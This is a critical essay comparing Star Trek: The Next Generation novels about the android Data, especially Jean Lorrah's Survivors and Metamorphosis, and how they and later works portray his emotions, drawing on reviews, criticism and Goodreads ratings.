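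Data doesn't get the emotion chip until the film *Star Trek: Generations*, as Edelglass mentions in a review of a later novel about him. If he had no emotions of any kind before then, Lorrah's version of him is impossible. The Mind Reels accepts this version and credits her with admitting what viewers already knew, that Data "has feelings of a sort" without the chip. Cranny-Francis seems to hold both views. She describes Data as "lacking in emotion" because he doesn't have the chip, but in the same article she describes his capacity for love. Perhaps Data already had quieter emotions, and the chip gave him stronger and more human ones. That would reconcile the two views, though Lorrah can't have intended it.

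Her defenders reply that the scripts she worked from were inconsistent. Data's speech is the best example. Bibliotica notes that he uses contractions "all over the place" in *Survivors*, although he supposedly can't in the series. That rule first appeared in "Datalore", which aired on January 18, 1988, halfway through the first season. The writers were still making changes during filming, and Spiner refused to shoot a scene until they had decided about the contractions. According to DeCandido, Data had used them repeatedly since the pilot and uses one or two more in "Datalore". The writers enforced the rule more firmly in the second season, which was probably too late for Lorrah to take it into account.

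Baffi, a Goodreads reviewer, extends this defence to Data's emotions, arguing that Data was more emotional in the first season. Octavia Cade thought him perhaps too emotional in the novel but found this forgivable in such an early book. Cade preferred that a writer who got Data wrong make him too emotional rather than not emotional enough.

The defence works better for Data's speech than for his feelings, because "Datalore" also dealt with his feelings. In that episode, the crew find and assemble Lore, an android whom Soong built before Data and who shows much more emotion. Lore frightened the colonists so badly that they asked Soong to take him apart, and Soong then made Data less human. Lorrah, who presumably saw the episode months before she wrote the book, could have learned from it that Soong knew how to give an android emotions and had held back with Data. But "less human" need not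 mean that Data feels nothing. The complaint is therefore fair if Lorrah's Data is judged against the later seasons, but much weaker if he is judged against the episodes she had seen by the spring of 1988.

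## Where does Survivors stand among the novels about Data?

Lorrah wasn't the first novelist to make Data more emotional than the scripts did. Diane Carey's *Ghost Ship*, the first original novel about the new crew, came out in the summer of 1988. Risingshadow's catalogue entry for *Ghost Ship* lists *Survivors* fourth in Pocket's numbered line, after *Ghost Ship*, *The Peacekeepers* and *The Children of Hamlin*. Carey was bolder than Lorrah in using her plot to settle whether Data is alive.

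### Ghost Ship

Carey had even less material to work from than Lorrah. According to Memory Beta's *Ghost Ship*, she wrote the book before the series premiered and relied on the scriptwriters' guide. Treklit's *Star Trek* (2018), a review of the novel, adds that she reportedly also had a few scripts. In her story, a creature in space absorbs people's minds and keeps them conscious without bodies. Its captives include the crew of a Soviet aircraft carrier, who want to die, and Picard has to decide whether to let them.

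Carey's Riker doesn't believe that Data is alive. Treklit's reviewer traces this to early descriptions of Riker as prejudiced against the android. In the summary by Adam, the Goodreads reader who later objected to Lorrah's Data, Riker shouts at Data that he isn't human, even though Starfleet has already judged him to be a living being, and Data stops seeing any point in imitating people. Later Data takes a shuttle out to confront the creature, and his hands shake because his programming resists disobeying orders. The creature takes his "life essence" and leaves behind a working machine with no personality. By the end, Grist writes in his review, Data has confirmation that he is truly "alive".

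Adam calls this impossible, and it certainly isn't evidence about real machines, since Carey invented a creature that could find a mind in one. Within the story, though, it is stronger evidence than anything Troi offers in *Survivors*, because nobody has to read Data's face or trust an admissions committee. The creature removes something from him, and the mechanism keeps running but the person is gone. But this mainly shows that Data has a mind, and Lorrah was more interested in what he feels and whether he knows he feels it.

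Both novelists assumed that Starfleet had settled Data's status before their stories began. "The Measure of a Man" reopened the question a few months after *Ghost Ship* was published, and Lorrah's second novel about Data starts from that episode.

### Metamorphosis

Pocket published *Metamorphosis* in March 1990 as its first "giant" novel about *The Next Generation*, a longer book outside the numbered line. Memory Alpha places the story immediately after the hearing on Data's rights. Michael, a Goodreads reviewer, reports that the crew resent Riker for having argued the case against Data, and he wished Lorrah had spent more than about a dozen pages on this. He came to like Katherine Pulaski, the ship's doctor in the second season, because she keeps asking why Data wants to be human when he has only just become an official life form of his own. Camille, another reader, thought Pulaski was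 merely being offensive about Data.

The Enterprise travels to the planet Elysia to investigate gravitational disturbances and meets Dare and his company again. In Memory Beta's summary, Data goes alone to look into stories of godlike aliens on an island. He meets and joins Thelia, a princess on a quest to unite her people with their neighbours. They pass a series of tests that seem designed for the two of them. Data wants only knowledge from the gods, but they offer to make him human, and he accepts.

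Data returns to the ship as a 27-year-old man who looks remarkably like Brent Spiner. He has to get used to sleep, food and fatigue, and requalify for his duties. One reader, Aimee, mainly remembered the book from high school for the scene where Data works out which sensation means he needs the toilet. Rindis thought Lorrah had imagined all this carefully. Alex found it odd that the crew expected Data to pass some tests and go straight back to work, when such a change should have put him in a psychiatric unit.

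Rindis includes emotions among the things Data discovers he has been missing. This is hard to reconcile with *Survivors*, in which he already knew frustration too well. The two books are consistent if a human body makes his feelings stronger or different in kind, but not if it gives him his first feelings.

The ship next visits the Samdian sector, whose inhabitants say that an unknown people called the Konor are attacking them. The Konor turn out to be Samdians who have developed what they take to be telepathy. They believe this proves that only they have souls, so they enslave or kill their neighbours and take away any children who share the ability. The Prime Directive forbids the Enterprise to intervene, but Dare's company stay behind to fight.

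Data, meanwhile, realises that he loves Thelia. He goes back to Elysia and finds her engaged to Sharn, the prince of the neighbouring land. The gods tell him that his decision to become human will lead to the deaths of Dare's whole company and a war among the major powers. They return him to the moment when he met Thelia. This time he hides from her, and Sharn joins her quest instead.

Lorrah then tells the Samdian story again with Data as an android. His machine brain can understand the Konor's signals, which means the Konor aren't truly telepathic, and the crew find a way for him to send signals back. The Konor accept him as one of their own, then discover that he is a machine. They begin to doubt that they speak through their souls and agree to peace talks.

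The best idea in the book is that an android passes the Konor's test for souls. The Konor could accept that a machine has a soul, but they apparently find it easier to doubt the test, and so they lose their reason for thinking that their neighbours have no souls. In *Survivors*, Troi trusts the Academy's entrance examination to show that Data has feelings. The Konor show how much harm people can do when they trust a test like that and somebody fails it.

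Data doesn't remember being human. According to Rindis, the memories still exist, but Data can't access them and notices only a little déjà vu. Rindis considers this a glaring fault in a well-written novel, because nearly two hundred pages might as well not have happened to any of the characters.

The lost memories also make it harder to say what Data learns. Cranny-Francis calls the novel a morality tale in which Data has to learn that he is happiest as an android. But in Memory Beta's summary he avoids the quest because he hears that his friends will die, which doesn't mean he was unhappy as a man. Without his memories, he can't compare the two lives afterwards. The second mission can teach him that an android is sometimes more useful than a human, but not that he is happier as one. Lorrah had little choice about the ending because, as The Mind Reels points out, novelists had to put everything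 back as they found it.

### Data as a different kind of man

Cranny-Francis says that a "love triangle" prompts Data's discovery of himself. Data, Thelia and Sharn form one such triangle, but the human Data also sleeps with another woman, whom The Mind Reels calls an old friend. He worries that he is "being unfair" to her, a worry she doesn't share. Cranny-Francis sees him as a man who still thinks like an android, so he keeps asking questions about sex and love.

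Cranny-Francis argues from this that Data offers a different model of masculinity. At first sight, he is an exaggerated version of the traditional man, since he is very strong, highly intelligent and unemotional. He is also technology, which industrial societies have long treated as a male domain. But because Data really is a machine, his difficulties with other people show how "mechanical" the traditional ideal is. She reads his wish to be human as a wish to escape that ideal, and compares his clumsy progress to that of many men trying to do the same.

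Other critics had said that Data often occupies a feminine role. He is gentle and caring, and stands outside the masculine mainstream of the "macho" Riker and the "coolly paternal" Picard. Cranny-Francis objects that calling gentleness a man's feminine side still treats it as belonging to women. She would rather count it as part of a new masculinity that combines "strength and nurturing, intellect and emotion".

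Her argument fits Data's scruples about his lover very well. It fits the plot less well, because if becoming human frees him from the stereotype, Lorrah then takes that freedom away. Cranny-Francis could reply that Data is honest and caring both as a man and as an android, as she says elsewhere in the article. But then Pulaski was right, and Data already had what mattered before he went to Elysia.

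### What readers made of the two novels

Lorrah has said very little about *Metamorphosis*. Jeff Ayers included one comment from her in *Voyages of Imagination*, which Bundy (2006) covered for the news site TrekToday. As Memory Alpha quotes it, she said only that she didn't put "the biggest thing readers object to" into the book. She didn't say what it was or who added it. The Mind Reels reports that some fans disliked Data's physical relationship and that Lorrah wasn't a fan of it either, but gives no source for her opinion. Readers on Goodreads also complain about the long quest, the lost memories and the repetition of the Samdian story, so it is unclear which objection she meant.

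Despite these complaints, *Metamorphosis* has the higher average on Goodreads. On June 3, 2026, its 1,769 ratings averaged about 3.75 stars out of five. *Survivors* averaged about 3.53 from 1,741 ratings on Goodreads on February 13, 2026. About 59 percent of the ratings for *Metamorphosis* were four or five stars, compared with 48 percent for *Survivors*. (*Ghost Ship* does worse than either, with an average of about 3.2.)

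The difference may reflect who reads a sequel more than which book is better. Readers who disliked *Survivors* had little reason to read its 371-page sequel, *Metamorphosis*. Camille and Sean Randall, two reviewers who already admired *Survivors*, enjoyed *Metamorphosis* but found the earlier book more satisfying or more moving.

### Later explanations of Data's feelings

In *Survivors*, nobody can point to a part of Data that produces his feelings. By the time Jeffrey Lang wrote *Immortal Coil* (2002), Data had his emotion chip. In Lang's novel, Data investigates the destruction of a new android that Starfleet has built. According to *Jeffrey Lang*, Literary Treks' notes to a podcast interview with him, Data is also dealing with the death of Juliana Tainer, whom he regards as his mother. He has to accept that he may live forever and lose everyone around him, as he lost Yar in *Survivors*.

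Barnes & Noble's *Star Trek The Next Generation #64* reproduces a chapter in which Data insists that an explosion at Bruce Maddox's laboratory was a crime. He has no evidence, but the official explanation "simply does not...feel right". Picard fears the strain has affected him and relieves him of duty. Troi disagrees. She has been monitoring Data's emotions all day, and the only one that really worried her came when he realised Picard didn't believe him. She suggests he is developing a way of thinking that goes beyond facts, which Picard recognises as intuition.

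Lorrah's Troi had to send Yar to look up school records, but Lang's Troi can feel Data's confusion and fear from across a table, so she doesn't need an argument about what self-awareness implies. Lang bases Data's emotions on the chip but lets his experience shape what he does with them. Troi describes his new ability as something his friends have been helping him work towards "for years".

David Mack began his *Cold Equations* trilogy (2012) after Data had died in the films. BingeBooks' *Cold Equations* includes the opening of the first volume, *The Persistence of Memory*. Before his death, Data copied his memories into B-4, a much simpler android Soong had built earlier. B-4 has never been able to access them consciously, and now they are destroying his mind. Maddox, who has become B-4's protector, thinks he may have to erase the memories to save him. Geordi La Forge, the Enterprise's chief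 engineer and Data's best friend, is horrified. Before they can decide, they discover that thieves have taken B-4 and the other androids in Maddox's care.

B-4 isn't anyone's friend, even though he holds a complete record of Data's friendships. So at the start of Mack's story, Data's attachments seem to depend on both his memories and a mind advanced enough to use them. Yar made half of this point in *Survivors* when she said that an android's personality would come from its own life experience. The restored Data of *Metamorphosis* is in a similar position to B-4, since he has memories of loving Thelia that he can't consciously use. Data returns after Mack's trilogy in Lang's sequel to it, *The Light Fantastic*, which the official *Star Trek* site announced in *AVAILABLE NOW*.

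### Yar's portrait on screen

On screen, the writers continued to show Data's bond with Yar mainly through her holographic portrait, which he packs in "The Measure of a Man". It appears again in "The Most Toys", as DeCandido (2023) points out in *Consequences that Haven't Happened Yet*, a review of "Surrender". "Surrender" is a 2023 episode of *Star Trek: Picard*, a later series about the captain in old age.

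In "Surrender", Data and Lore share one android body, with a partition between their minds. Their friends remove the partition in the hope that Data will win control. Data's memories then appear as objects in the shared mind, and Lore starts to seize them. The official site's *RECAP* describes how Data decides to hand them over. He first gives up the cube that holds Yar's image, which Lore immediately throws aside, then his playing cards, and finally his cat, Spot. But these memories make Data who he is, so Lore becomes Data by taking them all.

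Neither account connects the scene with Lorrah's novel. DeCandido takes the cube to represent the night in "The Naked Now", and the recap's notes link it to "Skin of Evil" and "The Measure of a Man". Lorrah had also drawn on "The Naked Now" and "Skin of Evil", which is enough to explain any resemblance.

During the struggle, Lore says that the love Data received was wasted on him because he couldn't feel any of it. Data answers that Spot taught him how to love. When he wakes and La Forge asks how he feels, he hesitates and says, "I feel." DeCandido calls this a beautiful moment and in many ways the culmination of all Data's earlier appearances. Data's answer about Spot is a little puzzling, though, because he had the cat during *The Next Generation*, before he had an emotion chip. If Spot taught him to love in those years, he must have been able to learn it without the chip.
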